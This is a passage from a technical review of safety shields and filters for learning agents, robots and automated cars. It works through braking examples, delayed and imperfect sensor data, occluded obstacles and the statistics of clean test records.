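| Two rotating walls | 28.3 | 4.5 | 11.5 | 12.7 |
| Two thicker rotating walls | 239.8 | 24.2 | −0.9 | 13.0 |

With the ordinary backup, the shield kept pushing the agent back out of the first opening, so the agent had little chance to learn what to do beyond it. The number of interventions sometimes rose during training because the agent headed more directly for the goal and the shield blocked it more often. With planned recoveries, the agent could learn from the shield's actions.

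The improvement was smaller for a two-wheeled robot among moving obstacles, where interventions fell from 144.9 to 105.2 per episode. Across all eight tasks with moving objects, the paper's table gives averages of 21 interventions with planned recovery and 90 without, a reduction of 76%. Its text gives different averages, 24.7 and 124.1.

Planning a recovery took 0.4 seconds per step, though Banerjee and colleagues expect faster code to reduce this considerably. The method also needs a perfect, deterministic model. In these tasks, the shield had an exact model of how the walls would turn.

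### Fail-safe plans for cars

Automated driving researchers use the same induction and call it fail-safe motion planning. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) describes a car that always has a verified fail-safe trajectory, such as braking to a stop. At each step, the planner looks for a new trajectory that also ends in a fail-safe option. If it finds none, the car follows the fail-safe trajectory it already has.

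The designer has to choose how hard the fail-safe manoeuvre brakes. Gentle braking is more comfortable, but the car has to start it earlier and so needs it more often. The 2018 paper uses 4 m/s² as a compromise. At that rate, a car travelling at 15 m/s takes 3.75 seconds to stop, and the prediction of other road users has to cover all of that time. Braking at 8 m/s² would halve that time.

*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (2020) adds such a safety layer to existing motion planners. The layer guarantees "legal safety", meaning the car never causes an accident as long as other road users obey the traffic rules. The paper reports that, in tests on critical urban situations recorded in real traffic, the car executed only safe trajectories, even with a planner that had no information about other road users. In *An Online Verification Framework for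 Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek, Koschi and Althoff also allow for measurement errors and disturbances acting on the car.

### A braking example with computing time

Suppose a car drives at 15 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. Its backup plan is to brake at 4 m/s², which stops the car in 28.1 metres. The computer works in cycles of 0.2 seconds and needs up to a full cycle to check a plan, so it checks the next plan while the car carries out the current one. Each check starts from where the car will be at the end of the cycle.

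In each plan, the vehicle holds its speed for one cycle, covering 3 metres, and then brakes to a stop. A plan is safe if it starts at least 31.1 metres from the obstacle.

| Time | Distance to obstacle | The car's action in this cycle | Result of the check for the next cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 35 m | Holds its speed | Safe, because the plan starts at 32 m |
| 0.2 s | 32 m | Holds its speed | Unsafe, because the plan starts at 29 m |
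| 0.4 s | 29 m | Starts braking, as in the last verified plan | – |

The car stops with 0.9 metres to spare.

If the shield did not account for its own computing time, it would measure 32 metres to the obstacle and approve the plan as safe 0.2 seconds later, when the car was only 29 metres away. The car would hold its speed for another cycle, start braking at 26 metres and hit the obstacle at about 4 m/s.

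The computer may also fail to finish a check in time. Bastani suggests treating an unfinished check as a failed one, so that a slow computer causes unnecessary braking instead of a crash. If the first check in the table were still running at 0.2 seconds, the car would brake from 32 metres and stop 3.9 metres before the obstacle.

With longer cycles, each plan has to start farther from the obstacle, even when every check finishes. If the computer needed 0.4 seconds, as the recovery planner of Banerjee and colleagues does, the car would travel 6 metres per cycle and each plan would have to start at least 34.1 metres away.

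### Brakes weaker than the model

These calculations assume that the real car brakes as the model predicts. If the brakes in the example delivered only 3.5 m/s², the car would hit the obstacle at 4.7 m/s, even though every check was correct under the model. The induction fails because the car no longer follows the path the shield simulated.

One remedy is to test whether the shield still works when the model's parameters change. Nesti and colleagues varied the parameters of their pendulum model by 5% and simulated recovery from many points on the edge of the region. The trusted controller recovered the pendulum every time, though they point out that such sampling can't provide an absolute guarantee.

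Another approach is to plan for the weakest brakes the car might have. With braking of 3.5 m/s², a plan in the example must start 35.1 metres from the obstacle. If the brakes might deliver as little as 2 m/s² on a wet road, the plan must always start 59.3 metres away.

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) reduces this caution as the robot learns more about its surroundings. The designer writes a safety rule with adjustable bounds and proves it in advance using a logic for hybrid systems. During operation, the shield inserts the tightest bounds known so far into the rule. If measurements showed that the brakes always deliver at least 3.5 m/s², the required distance would fall from 59.3 to 35.1 metres without a new proof.

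This gives a hard guarantee if the bounds are certain to be true, but only a probabilistic one if they come from noisy measurements and hold with, say, 99% probability. The paper describes updating the bounds soundly and efficiently as a great challenge in itself.

### Learning the model from data

When nobody can write down a suitable model, the robot can learn one. Goodall and Belardinelli's earlier work on approximate shielding uses a world model, a neural network trained to predict what happens next. The shield simulates many possible futures in this model and overrides the agent if too many end in a violation.

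An approximate shield needs more simulations as the permitted risk gets smaller. To show with 95% confidence that an action fails less than once in 100,000 attempts, it needs about 300,000 simulations without a failure. Even then, this statistical evidence applies only to the learned model, and its usefulness depends on how accurate that model is.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) replaces sampling with a calculation. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an error range with each prediction, narrow where the robot has plenty of data and wide where it has little. The shield predicts the states that would result from the agent's action and the backup that follows it. These predictions form a series of ellipsoids, each of which contains the robot's true state with high probability.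 The shield allows the action if all the ellipsoids lie in the safe set and the last one lies in the region where the backup works forever.

The guarantee is probabilistic, and the permitted risks add up. If the permitted risk is 1 in 10,000 at each step, the agent has a proven chance of at least 90% of staying safe for 1,000 steps. The proof also requires realistic error ranges and prediction errors that roughly follow a bell curve. It assumes that the designer already has a backup controller and a region in which it always works, which is demanding for a robot whose dynamics are supposed to be unknown.

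By the end of training, the shielded agents had no violations in any of the ten simulated tasks. They had some early in training, before the error ranges became reliable. On a real robot, these early violations could do as much damage as later ones.

The learned shield's return was the best or tied for best among methods without violations in seven of the ten tasks. Bastani's shield and the dynamic shield of Banerjee and colleagues had the advantage of an exact model and no noise. In one obstacle task, the learned shield still averaged 22.9 points against the dynamic shield's 20.2, a difference smaller than the uncertainty over five runs. When a cart had to move at a set speed while balancing a pole, the learned shield averaged 30.7 and the dynamic shield averaged 65.1.

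The most complex task was Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with 11 state variables. The shield intervened at every step. The robot received the full 1,000 points for staying upright but apparently none for hopping forward. Bastani's shield and the dynamic shield scored the same. Goodall and Belardinelli conclude that the method depends critically on the backup controller and the size of the region where it is known to work.

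### Protecting against a whole set of models

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues combine learning with a safety game. Their shield uses a range for each transition probability in a Markov decision process and assumes the worst values in those ranges.

If the cart's slippery brake slips once in 20 tests, the best estimate of the slip rate is 5%, but a 95% confidence interval runs from 0.1% to 25%. At (2, 2), where the cart needs two successful braking steps, the shield has to allow for a crash risk of up to 44%. If the brake slips 50 times in 1,000 tests, the upper limit is 6.5% and the crash risk is at most 13%. If the true slip rate is 5%, the crash risk is 9.75%.

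A shield that used only the best estimate could be far too optimistic. A brake that slips 5% of the time has a 36% chance of passing 20 tests without slipping, and if it did, the shield would treat it as perfectly reliable.

The proof guarantees that the chance of a violation stays below the chosen limit if the ranges contain all the true probabilities, which the method can ensure with, for example, 95% confidence. The user has to know in advance which transitions are possible, or at least the smallest probability a possible transition can have, because otherwise no number of tests can rule out a rare event that hasn't happened yet.

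Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that, in a finite model, their shield can allow every safe policy. It can do so because the agent must divide its remaining risk among the possible next states in advance. In the example of Heck and colleagues, where a robot in a building may take a dangerous door in one room but not in both, the agent could assign all of the risk to the left room and none to the right. This gives the shield information that it lacks in the original example, which explains the apparent conflict between the two results.

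The tests used small models of media streaming, a gridworld and Pac-Man, with between 10 and 20,000 samples of each action in each state. The robust shields met the safety threshold whenever there was enough data to build them, while a shield based on best estimates often missed it with small or moderate samples. Each safety measurement used only 15 episodes, so the proof is much stronger evidence than the tests. But the samples came from a simulator, and the proof doesn't show that a real robot's probabilities would lie within the same ranges.

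### A four-legged robot on a tether

*Shield-Loco* protects a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot that a learned policy steers from one foothold to the next. Its filter simulates the planned footholds with a full physics model, which takes a long time to run. If the simulation predicts a collision, the filter tests hundreds of alternative sequences and sends the robot a safer foothold. According to the paper, it is extremely hard to determine from which states a walking robot can always recover, so the filter has no verified backup, and it offers no formal guarantee.

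The computation runs on an external computer tethered to the robot. On the real robot, looking eight footholds ahead instead of six made interventions less aggressive but doubled the planning time. The robot completed all its runs with both settings.

Simulations showed the disadvantage of slow planning more clearly. The table gives results for one of the three search methods. A planned violation is a planning step in which the chosen sequence still broke a safety rule, and an actual violation is a time step in which the robot touched an obstacle.

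| Setting | Planning time | Planned violations | Actual violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 search round | 130 ms | 12.8 | 29.5 |
| 3 search rounds | 259 ms | 9.1 | 28.6 |
| 6 search rounds | 639 ms | 6.5 | 45.8 |
| 4 footholds ahead | 230 ms | 6.5 | 31.0 |
| 6 footholds ahead | 321 ms | 7.6 | 29.5 |
| 8 footholds ahead | 797 ms | 7.9 | 40.2 |

Using six search rounds instead of one halved planned violations but raised actual violations by 55%. The robot kept walking while the computer searched, so the plan was out of date by the time it was ready. *Shield-Loco* describes this trade-off as probably fundamental to filters that plan while the robot moves.

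Faster planning would not prevent every collision. Most of the violations happened because a leg hit something while swinging between two safe footholds, or because the policy took an extra step that the filter had not requested. In these simulations, the filter was given the exact shape and position of every obstacle.

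## Acting on late, partial and mistaken sensor data

A shield for a grid world receives the exact state at every step, but a vehicle's sensor data arrives late, covers only part of the surroundings and is sometimes wrong.

### Deciding with old information

Suppose a car travels at 15 m/s and its sensor data reaches the shield 1.5 seconds late. The car covers 22.5 metres in that time, which is also the distance it needs to stop if it brakes at 5 m/s². A shield that treated the data as current would not start braking for a pedestrian until the car had reached them.

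The shield can correct for the car's own movement because it has a record of the commands the car has carried out since the measurement. It has no such record for the pedestrian, who can move at up to 2 m/s and may now be 3 metres from their reported position. Without the delay, a car 22.5 metres away could keep its speed if the pedestrian was more than 3 metres from its path, but with the delay, the reported position has to be more than 6 metres from the path.

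*Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) handles late observations with a delayed safety game. The shield has an old state and the actions the agent has taken since. It computes every state that could have resulted, and allows an action only if the agent can stay safe whichever of these states it is in, given that later observations will be just as late. If the delay varies, the shield uses the longest possible delay.

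*Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025), a doctoral thesis that develops this work further, gives an example on a 7×9 grid. In each step, the robot moves by up to one cell, and then the surroundings push it by up to one cell. The last report puts the robot at (2, 5), and it has moved up since, so it is now at (2, 6) or in one of the four neighbouring cells. If it moves right, it could end up in any of 13 cells centred on (3, 6). Neither of the two forbidden cells, (4, 4) and (6, 7), is among them, so the move is safe. With a delay of three steps, the shield can no longer keep the robot safe if it is in any of four cells near the forbidden ones.

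The thesis also shows that delay does no harm when the surroundings can respond to each command in only one way, because the shield can then calculate the present state exactly. This is true of the cart when its brake is reliable. If the brake sometimes slips, the shield can't calculate the cart's current speed from the commands alone.

Storing the actions makes the shield larger. With three possible actions and a delay of three steps, it needs 27 entries for every old state. To limit the computation, the algorithm first solves the game without a delay and then lengthens the delay one step at a time. It discards lost states at each step, since a state that is lost with a short delay is also lost with a longer one.

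### Crossing cars and pedestrians in CARLA

Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested their shields in the driving simulator CARLA, using its built-in driver, modified to drive more recklessly. In the first scenario, two cars approach a crossing without traffic lights. The shield controls one car and must prevent a collision no matter how the other accelerates or brakes.

The model divides each car's distance to the crossing into steps of 2 metres, up to 100 metres, and its speed into steps of 1 m/s, up to 20 m/s. For two cars, this gives about 1.1 million states. Every half second, each car accelerates, brakes or coasts. The model is deliberately pessimistic. It assumes strong acceleration and braking of only 2 m/s², so a car at 15 m/s needs 56 metres to stop.

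The game counts it as a collision if both cars are equally far from the crossing. This rule is crude because it forbids both cars from being 50 metres away, but allows one to be in the crossing while the other is 2 metres from it. The pessimistic motion model presumably makes up for some of this.

In the second scenario, a car approaches pedestrians at a crosswalk. A pedestrian can move 1 metre in any direction per half-second step. A state is unsafe only if the car is moving faster than 2 m/s and is less than 5 metres from a pedestrian in front of it, so the requirement doesn't rule out hitting someone at walking pace.

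| Delay | Time to compute the shield, crossing cars | Time to compute the shield, pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 s | 0.8 s |
| 0.5 s (1 step) | 13 s | 9 s |
| 1 s (2 steps) | 48 s | 34 s |
| 1.5 s (3 steps) | 167 s | 119 s |

The second and third steps of delay each multiplied the computing time by about 3.5, close to the factor of three from remembering one more action. A finer time step would therefore greatly increase the computing time. With steps of 0.25 seconds, a delay of 1.5 seconds would be six steps long, and if the computing time kept growing at the same rate, the shield for the crossing would take about two hours to compute, even with cells of the same size.

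With longer delays, the shield braked earlier. It also switched on and off several times during a single approach, because it kept preparing for actions the other car didn't take. The shielded car never violated the requirement in either scenario. Cano Córdoba and colleagues varied the starting positions and speeds but don't give the number of tests, so these results can't be used to estimate a failure rate.

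In the pedestrian scenario, the game occasionally reached states in which the shield had no allowed action. The researchers attribute this to discretisation errors. The proof rules out such states, so reaching one means that the car's behaviour no longer matches the model and the guarantee no longer applies. Cano Córdoba acknowledges that the shield's behaviour is undefined there, and expects a finer model to make the errors negligible.

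Delay also reduces what an agent can achieve. In another grid world, a robot collected treasure while a child chased it. As the delay rose from zero to three steps, the robot's average score over 2,000 steps fell from 42.5 to 26.8 with a post-shield and from 50.1 to 30.2 with a pre-shield. The post-shield replaced each unsafe action with the action that left the robot, on average, the most steps away from a collision.

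### Keeping track of what the agent can't see

An agent with limited sight also has to choose actions knowing only a set of states it might be in. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models this situation as an MDP in which the agent receives an observation at each step instead of the state, and different states can produce the same observation.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2023) compute shields for such models. The shield keeps a list of all states the agent could be in. After each action, it replaces the list with the states that the action could have led to and that fit the new observation. It allows an action only if the agent can still stay safe afterwards, whichever list results.

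The shield needs a model of which moves are possible, but not how likely they are. If the requirement only forbids certain states, the model may include moves that can't happen. If the agent must also be able to reach a goal, the model has to contain exactly the possible moves.

Carr and colleagues tested the shields on six small grid tasks, such as reaching a goal while avoiding a moving robot that the agent can see only from nearby. In one run, the shield blocked two directions because the other robot might have been there, and the agent scanned to locate it. Averaged over the tasks, an agent trained without a shield violated the requirement in 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes, while the shielded agent never violated it. Giving the unshielded agent the list of possible states did not make it safe.

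They also tried removing the shield after 1,000 episodes. Agents that lost it all at once had 1,867 violations during training and 502 afterwards, compared with 27 and 5 for agents whose shield was phased out. So an agent can learn much of what a shield enforces if it gets some experience of acting without one, which the agents in the Snake study lacked. But only the agents that kept the shield had no violations.

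Each shield took at most a few minutes to compute, although fifty states can form about a quadrillion different lists. The method is practical only because an agent encounters few of them.

### Blind corners

A parked van can hide a person who is about to step into the road. By the time the person comes into view, the car may already be in an inevitable collision state, so even an instant reaction would be too late. The shield therefore has to allow for people who might be hidden from its sensors.

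Allowing for people the sensors can't see can make a car drive slowly even when nobody is there. A car that has to slow to 18 km/h for a person standing 1 metre from its path would also have to slow to 18 km/h for a van whose corner is 1 metre from its path, because someone could be standing behind the van.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *OcclusionCBF*, developed a safety filter for hidden obstacles that move. It works in three steps:

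1. It encloses each hidden region in a polygon and lets the polygon grow at the highest speed an obstacle can have. An extra margin covers the size of the robot and the obstacle, as well as measurement errors.
2. It simulates a backup manoeuvre and checks that the robot stays outside the growing polygons until it reaches a state in which the backup can keep it safe.
3. It chooses the command closest to the agent's that keeps the backup available.

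The calculation takes milliseconds. In randomised simulations, the filter completed more runs without a collision than five other methods at every obstacle density tested, and it worked on a real robot. It gives a hard guarantee, provided that the speed limit is correct and the polygons cover every place where an obstacle could be hidden. The hidden regions can change abruptly when the robot gets a new view, so the robot's state must pass a new check after each update.

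A car can be less cautious if it remembers what it has seen. If the space behind a van was empty one second ago, a pedestrian who walks at 2 m/s can now be at most 2 metres inside it. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) combines this reasoning with a planner that considers what the car might see next. The car can move forward to get a better view, as long as it could still avoid a collision if someone appeared. In a difficult simulated scenario, this made the car less cautious while keeping the safety guarantee.

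In *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025) imagine "phantom vehicles" in the hidden areas, calculate where they could go, and derive a speed limit for the car from the result. Their planner then optimises two trajectories together in real time, one for exploring and one to fall back on.

### When the camera is wrong

These methods treat hidden areas as dangerous but assume the sensors are right about everything else. If the camera has a clear view of a pedestrian but its software reports an empty road, the shield will not brake the car. It can allow for such errors only if someone has measured how often they happen.

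Conformal prediction can turn these measurements into a guarantee, as it does for predictions of people's movements. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) uses it to make a neural network output a set of states instead of a single one. The set contains the true state with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The shield allows only actions that are safe in every state in the set.

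The test case is an aircraft that follows the centre line of a taxiway using a camera. A small wheeled robot took the aircraft's place in a simulator. The network had to choose among 15 states, which combine five distances to the centre line with three headings. If the set contains one state too far left and another too far right, steering either way may be unsafe, and the shield may have no action it can allow.

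Raising the probability from 95% to 99% or 99.5% made the aircraft less likely to leave the taxiway but much more likely to get stuck. At 95%, the shielded aircraft completed its run more often than one whose shield made no allowance for the network's errors, but at the higher settings it did so less often.

### What an error rate does to a guarantee

Suppose a shield would give a hard guarantee with perfect perception, but each image gives it a set of possible states that contains the true state with a probability of 99.5%. The proof then holds only while every set contains the true state. Each image adds 0.5 percentage points to the upper bound on the risk of a safety violation, so at ten images a second, the bound reaches 100% after 20 seconds. The real risk may be far lower, because many errors are harmless, but the proof doesn't establish this.

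More labelled data improves the guarantee only slowly, because conformal prediction with k labelled test images can't certify an error rate below 1 in k + 1. If the vehicle processes ten images a second, meeting Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' target of one fatal accident per billion hours this way would take about 36 trillion labelled images.

Even the 99.5% applies only to images like those used to measure it. Scarbro and colleagues photographed the taxiway from random positions, but a shielded aircraft doesn't visit positions at random. They therefore leave proving safety under imperfect perception to future work, both for single actions and for whole runs.

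Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, avoid this problem by measuring error rates separately for each state, so it doesn't matter how often the agent visits each one. Because the data is limited, they use a range for each error rate. The shield combines these ranges with all earlier observations to calculate how likely each state is, and allows an action only if its worst-case probability of being safe is at least a chosen threshold β.

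Their numerical example fits a robot in front of a passage that may be clear or blocked. Before looking, the robot considers it 40–60% likely that the passage is clear. Its camera reports "clear" in 70–90% of cases when the passage is clear, and in 20–40% when it is blocked. If the camera now reports "clear", the worst case is

0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 54%,

and the best case is 87%. If β is 60%, the shield doesn't let the robot drive on, although the passage is probably clear. It would have to look again.

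The guarantee depends on the measured ranges containing the true error rates, which they do with a chosen confidence, such as 95%. In that case, the agent stays safe for H steps with a probability of at least β^H, provided that actions judged safe never lead out of the safe region when the state is known. With β = 0.95, this lower bound is 36% for 20 steps. A car that makes ten decisions a second would need a β of about 0.99998 to raise the bound to 99% for one minute.

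Measuring error rates for each state doesn't help if those rates change after testing, for example because the test images contain no fog and the vehicle later drives through it. The model also treats errors in successive images as independent once the state is known. If a camera misses a pedestrian in 5% of images and the errors are independent, it misses them three times in a row with a probability of about 0.01%. But if it misses the pedestrian because of a dark coat, it may miss them in the next two images for the same reason, which would make three misses in a row more likely.

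### The cost of a cautious estimate

Scarbro and Mangal compared several shields on two tasks, with 200 simulated runs per setting. The first task was the taxiing aircraft, with error rates from real perception data. The second was a 7×7 grid with obstacles, in which the agent receives only three different observations. A run failed if the agent reached an unsafe state, and got stuck if the shield blocked every action. The table shows each shield at the setting with the fewest failures.

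| What the shield uses | Aircraft: failed | Stuck | Safe | Grid: failed | Stuck | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest observation only | 8.5% | 91.5% | 0% | 1–2% | 98–99% | about 0% |
| All observations, best estimate of error rates | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% | 16% | 52% | 32% |
| All observations, full range of error rates | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% | 6% | 80% | 14% |

Allowing for the full range of error rates reduced failures in both tasks. It also slightly increased the share of safe runs for the aircraft, but more than halved that share on the grid because the agent often got stuck.

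Carr and colleagues' shield did worse here than in their own tests. It treats a state with a probability of 49% the same as one with a probability of 0.01%, so a single unlikely confusion between states can block an action. It found no safe strategy for the aircraft. On the grid, a modified version of one of their own tasks, it left the agent stuck in nearly every run.

Tracking the full range also takes a lot of computation. It was practical for the aircraft's 16 states and the grid's 50, but not for a task with 82. Shields that are given the exact state can handle billions of states. A version that samples possible beliefs needs less computation and could run on every task, but it has no proven guarantee.

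In the 82-state task of balancing a pole on a cart, each observation almost identified the state. Every shield that could run kept the agent safe in about 97–99% of runs at its best settings, and none got the agent stuck. Where better sensors are an option, they may therefore help more than a more elaborate shield.

### A safety filter that uses only a camera

*Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a neural network that corrects the agent's commands without explicitly estimating the state. The network receives three recent camera images, the robot's speed and the agent's command, and outputs a corrected command. It needs no map and no separate program to locate people. Each decision takes 9.2 milliseconds on the robot's own computer.

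The network learned by imitating a control barrier filter in a photorealistic simulation of each test site. The filter had access to exact positions in the simulator, but it reacted only to obstacles that appeared in the three images, so that the network wouldn't have to imitate reactions to obstacles missing from its input. The filter also kept an extra margin in case a person changed speed or direction. Without that margin, the robot controlled by the network hit a person in 15.3% of simulated runs instead of 10.8%.

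The real-world test had 180 runs at three sites, and half of the runs used the filter. Three different navigation programs steered the robot, and five people who did not appear in the training data served as moving obstacles.

| Outcome | Without filter (90 runs) | With filter (90 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 37 | 62 |
| Hit a person | 29 | 10 |
| Hit a stationary obstacle | 22 | 9 |
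| Ran out of time | 2 | 9 |

The filter reduced collisions from 51 to 19, and the robot reached its goal more often, even though it sometimes slowed down so much that it ran out of time. More than a fifth of the filtered runs still ended in a collision.

Yoo and colleagues describe the teacher's margin as a precaution, not a probabilistic guarantee. The proof for a barrier filter doesn't apply to a network that imitates one, so the evidence for the network's safety is statistical. That evidence covers only the three sites, because each site has its own trained network. Yoo and colleagues leave a single filter that works in unfamiliar places to future work.

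## What tests on simulators, robots, aircraft and cars have shown

### A shield for a car that parks itself

Cano Córdoba took a probabilistic shield from a model of a particular car to a realistic driving simulator, which according to the thesis nobody had done before. The car must drive itself through a car park where people are walking. A planner computes the route, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning follows it using the pedals and steering wheel. The shield checks only the pedals, and only to keep the car from hitting pedestrians.

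To compute the shield, Cano Córdoba needed a Markov decision process with a probability for every way the car might respond to its pedals. These numbers came from a digital twin, a program that reproduces how one research vehicle, the Simrod, moves on an empty road. Project partners supplied the twin as a sealed unit. Cano Córdoba could set a starting speed and a pedal position, let the twin run for one time step and read off the result, but could not look inside. The procedure had four steps:

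1. Choose 11 reference speeds from 0 to 10 m/s and 7 pedal positions, from three-quarters braking to three-quarters throttle.
2. For each of the 77 combinations, run the twin 100 times with speeds and pedal positions close to the reference values.
3. Use the share of runs that end in each speed cell as the probability of that change in speed.
4. Fit a single value for the distance the car covers.

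If the speed drops by one cell in 30 of the 100 runs, the model gives that outcome a probability of 30%. But an outcome that happens once in 1,000 steps has a 90% chance of never appearing in 100 runs, in which case the model gives it a probability of zero. Grids built by sampling have the same weakness.

In the twin's data, pedal position correlated strongly with the change in speed, and speed with the distance covered, as the procedure assumes. So the finite model resembles the twin, but these checks can't show whether the twin resembles the real car. The model's cells may also be coarse. They are 2 metres and 2 m/s wide according to the thesis's conversion formula, although a remark about the scaling factor suggests 0.5 metres and 0.5 m/s.

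The pedestrian model is much simpler. In every time step, the person moves at a random velocity along each axis, with a standard deviation of 2 m/s for adults, 1 m/s for elderly people and 3 m/s for children. A typical adult therefore moves at about 2.8 m/s, a jogging pace, but changes direction at random at every step. If each step lasts half a second, these moves largely cancel out, and after 4 seconds the modelled adult is typically 4 metres from the starting point. Someone walking straight across the car park at 1.4 m/s would be 5.6 metres away. Cano Córdoba acknowledges that real people have inertia but considers the error tolerable because pedestrians are slow.

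The program Tempest turned the two models into a lookup table. The shield allows an action if its chance of avoiding a collision is at least λ times the best chance available in that state. With λ = 0.9 and a best chance of 95%, the shield allows every action with at least an 85.5% chance of avoiding a collision. If the best chance is only 50%, the threshold falls to 45%. The shield always allows the safest action, as does the shield of Jansen and colleagues. It sets no fixed limit on the total risk of a drive.

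Each table covers one pedestrian. When several people are near the car, the program allows only the actions that all their tables permit, much as Corsi and colleagues combine shields for single obstacles. Unlike their method, the program doesn't ensure that at least one action remains, and the shield's behaviour is undefined when none does. Cano Córdoba never saw this happen, because hard braking is nearly always safe at parking speed.

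### Twenty scenes in Prescan

The test compared the shield with an automatic emergency brake, which reacts only to the expected time until a collision. Cano Córdoba generated 20 random arrangements of pedestrians in the driving simulator Prescan and ran each for 20 seconds with the brake alone, the shield alone, and both. When both were triggered, the brake took priority.

| Average over 20 scenes | Emergency brake only | Both | Shield only |
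|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to pedestrian | 4.20 m | 3.95 m | 4.07 m |
| Time with emergency brake active | 19% | 8% | – |
| Use of brake pedal (0 to 1) | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Use of throttle pedal (0 to 1) | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Distance to goal | 13.2 m | 14.2 m | 12.8 m |
| Jerk | 1.00 m/s³ | 0.93 m/s³ | 0.65 m/s³ |
| Time to collision | 4.2 s | 4.4 s | 4.0 s |

Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, which passengers feel as jolting. The shield caused about a third less jerk than the emergency brake because it began to brake earlier and more gently. But jerk varied a lot between scenes, with standard deviations of 0.80 for the brake and 0.65 for the shield, so 20 scenes may be too few to confirm the difference. When the two systems ran together, the emergency brake was active for less than half as long as when it ran alone. But the car used its brake pedal more than with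 either system alone and stayed further from its goal, which Cano Córdoba takes as a sign of excessive caution.

These figures describe comfort and efficiency better than safety. The thesis does not report the number of collisions because Cano Córdoba designed every scene so that the car would hit someone unless a safety system intervened. The distances to pedestrians were about the same in all three set-ups, and the car drove for less than seven minutes in total in each.

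Cano Córdoba lists the lack of steering control as a limitation of the model, since a slight turn would sometimes avoid a pedestrian with less disruption than braking. A larger model could include steering and more realistic pedestrians but would take more computing time. I consider the result a working pipeline because a shield computed from a finite model can run inside a car's control software and brake smoothly.

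### How much a clean record proves

Even a report of no collisions in 20 scenes would have left a wide range of possible failure rates. Suppose a robot fails in a fraction p of its runs. The probability that it completes n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n clean runs. If the true rate were higher than this, a record this clean would turn up less than one time in 20.

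| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in a million |

The bound is close to 3/n for more than about 30 runs. Only a simulator can supply the numbers in the last row, as one did for the bouncing-ball shield.

The formula assumes that the runs are independent and come from the same mix of situations the robot will meet in use. Twenty runs past a similar obstacle in similar light test roughly one situation. The bound then applies only to that situation and doesn't limit the failure rate with a different obstacle or on a wet floor.

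### Ten runs with a ground robot

Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, tested a safety filter on a delivery robot that drives at a constant speed, so it must avoid obstacles by steering rather than braking. The filter takes the measured distance to the nearest obstacle and subtracts a correction for the robot's limited ability to turn. A neural network trained on Hamilton–Jacobi solutions supplies the correction. Because the correction is never negative, the filter can't classify a point inside a detected obstacle as safe, even if the network is wrong. Outside the obstacle, the correction can still be too small, which can make an unsafe point appear safe.

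The robot drove through ten random layouts of stationary obstacles. In a separate test, where one or two pedestrians crossed its path, the robot used a planner instead of the filter. The planner had a learned limit on where its plans may end. The pedestrians walked faster than the robot's top speed of 0.5 m/s.

| Method | Stationary layouts completed, of 10 | Pedestrian trials completed, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
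| Planner that keeps its distance from obstacles | 2 | 4 |
| Planner with a barrier condition | 4 | 7 |
| Planner that avoids velocities leading to a collision | – | 7 |
| Planner with a learned limit on where plans may end | 7 | 10 |
| First planner plus the safety filter | 10 | – |

Ten trials are enough to show that the filter helps, because the first planner failed in eight layouts without it and in none with it. If the filter made no difference, all eight failures would occur in the unfiltered runs less than once in 2,000 times. The comparison between ten successes and seven is much weaker evidence, because all three failures would occur in the group with seven successes by chance about one time in ten.

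The upper bound on the failure rate is 26% for both perfect scores, so neither establishes that the rate is low. Derajić also warns that the percentages from the pedestrian trials have substantial sampling uncertainty.

Larger simulated tests in the same dissertation show that ten runs can miss a substantial failure rate. A version of the filter for a quadrotor flew through 200 simulated forests and succeeded in 91.5% of them. A robot with that success rate has a 41% chance of completing ten runs in a row. The pedestrian planner succeeded in 76% to 82% of its simulated runs, depending on how far ahead it planned. At 80%, the chance of ten successes in a row is 11%. This simulated task was harder, with six obstacles that moved faster than the robot and suddenly reversed at the edges of the area, violating the planner's assumption that they would keep going straight.

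A third method extends the filter to crowds. It learns a barrier for one robot and one pedestrian, then combines the barrier values for everyone in view. In simulation, the robot had to cross an area full of pedestrians without stopping, and they never made way for it. It succeeded in about 95% of runs with 5 pedestrians, 92% with 10 and 82% with 15. Several people can together block every escape route, even if the robot could avoid each of them alone. Derajić also lists two other possible causes of failure. Pedestrians may turn more sharply than the model allows, and the robot may detect people too late because its detection range is 3.3 metres. The experiments don't show how many failures each cause produced.

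On the physical robots, the barrier value sometimes fell slightly below zero, meaning the robots were briefly outside the filter's safe region. They hit nothing, partly because Derajić had enlarged the obstacles by a safety margin.

### Twenty runs with a robot arm

In *CarryOn*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to move a carrot in a space without obstacles, then put an obstacle in the way. The arm completed all 20 runs without touching anything it shouldn't when it had a shield, and none of 20 when it didn't.

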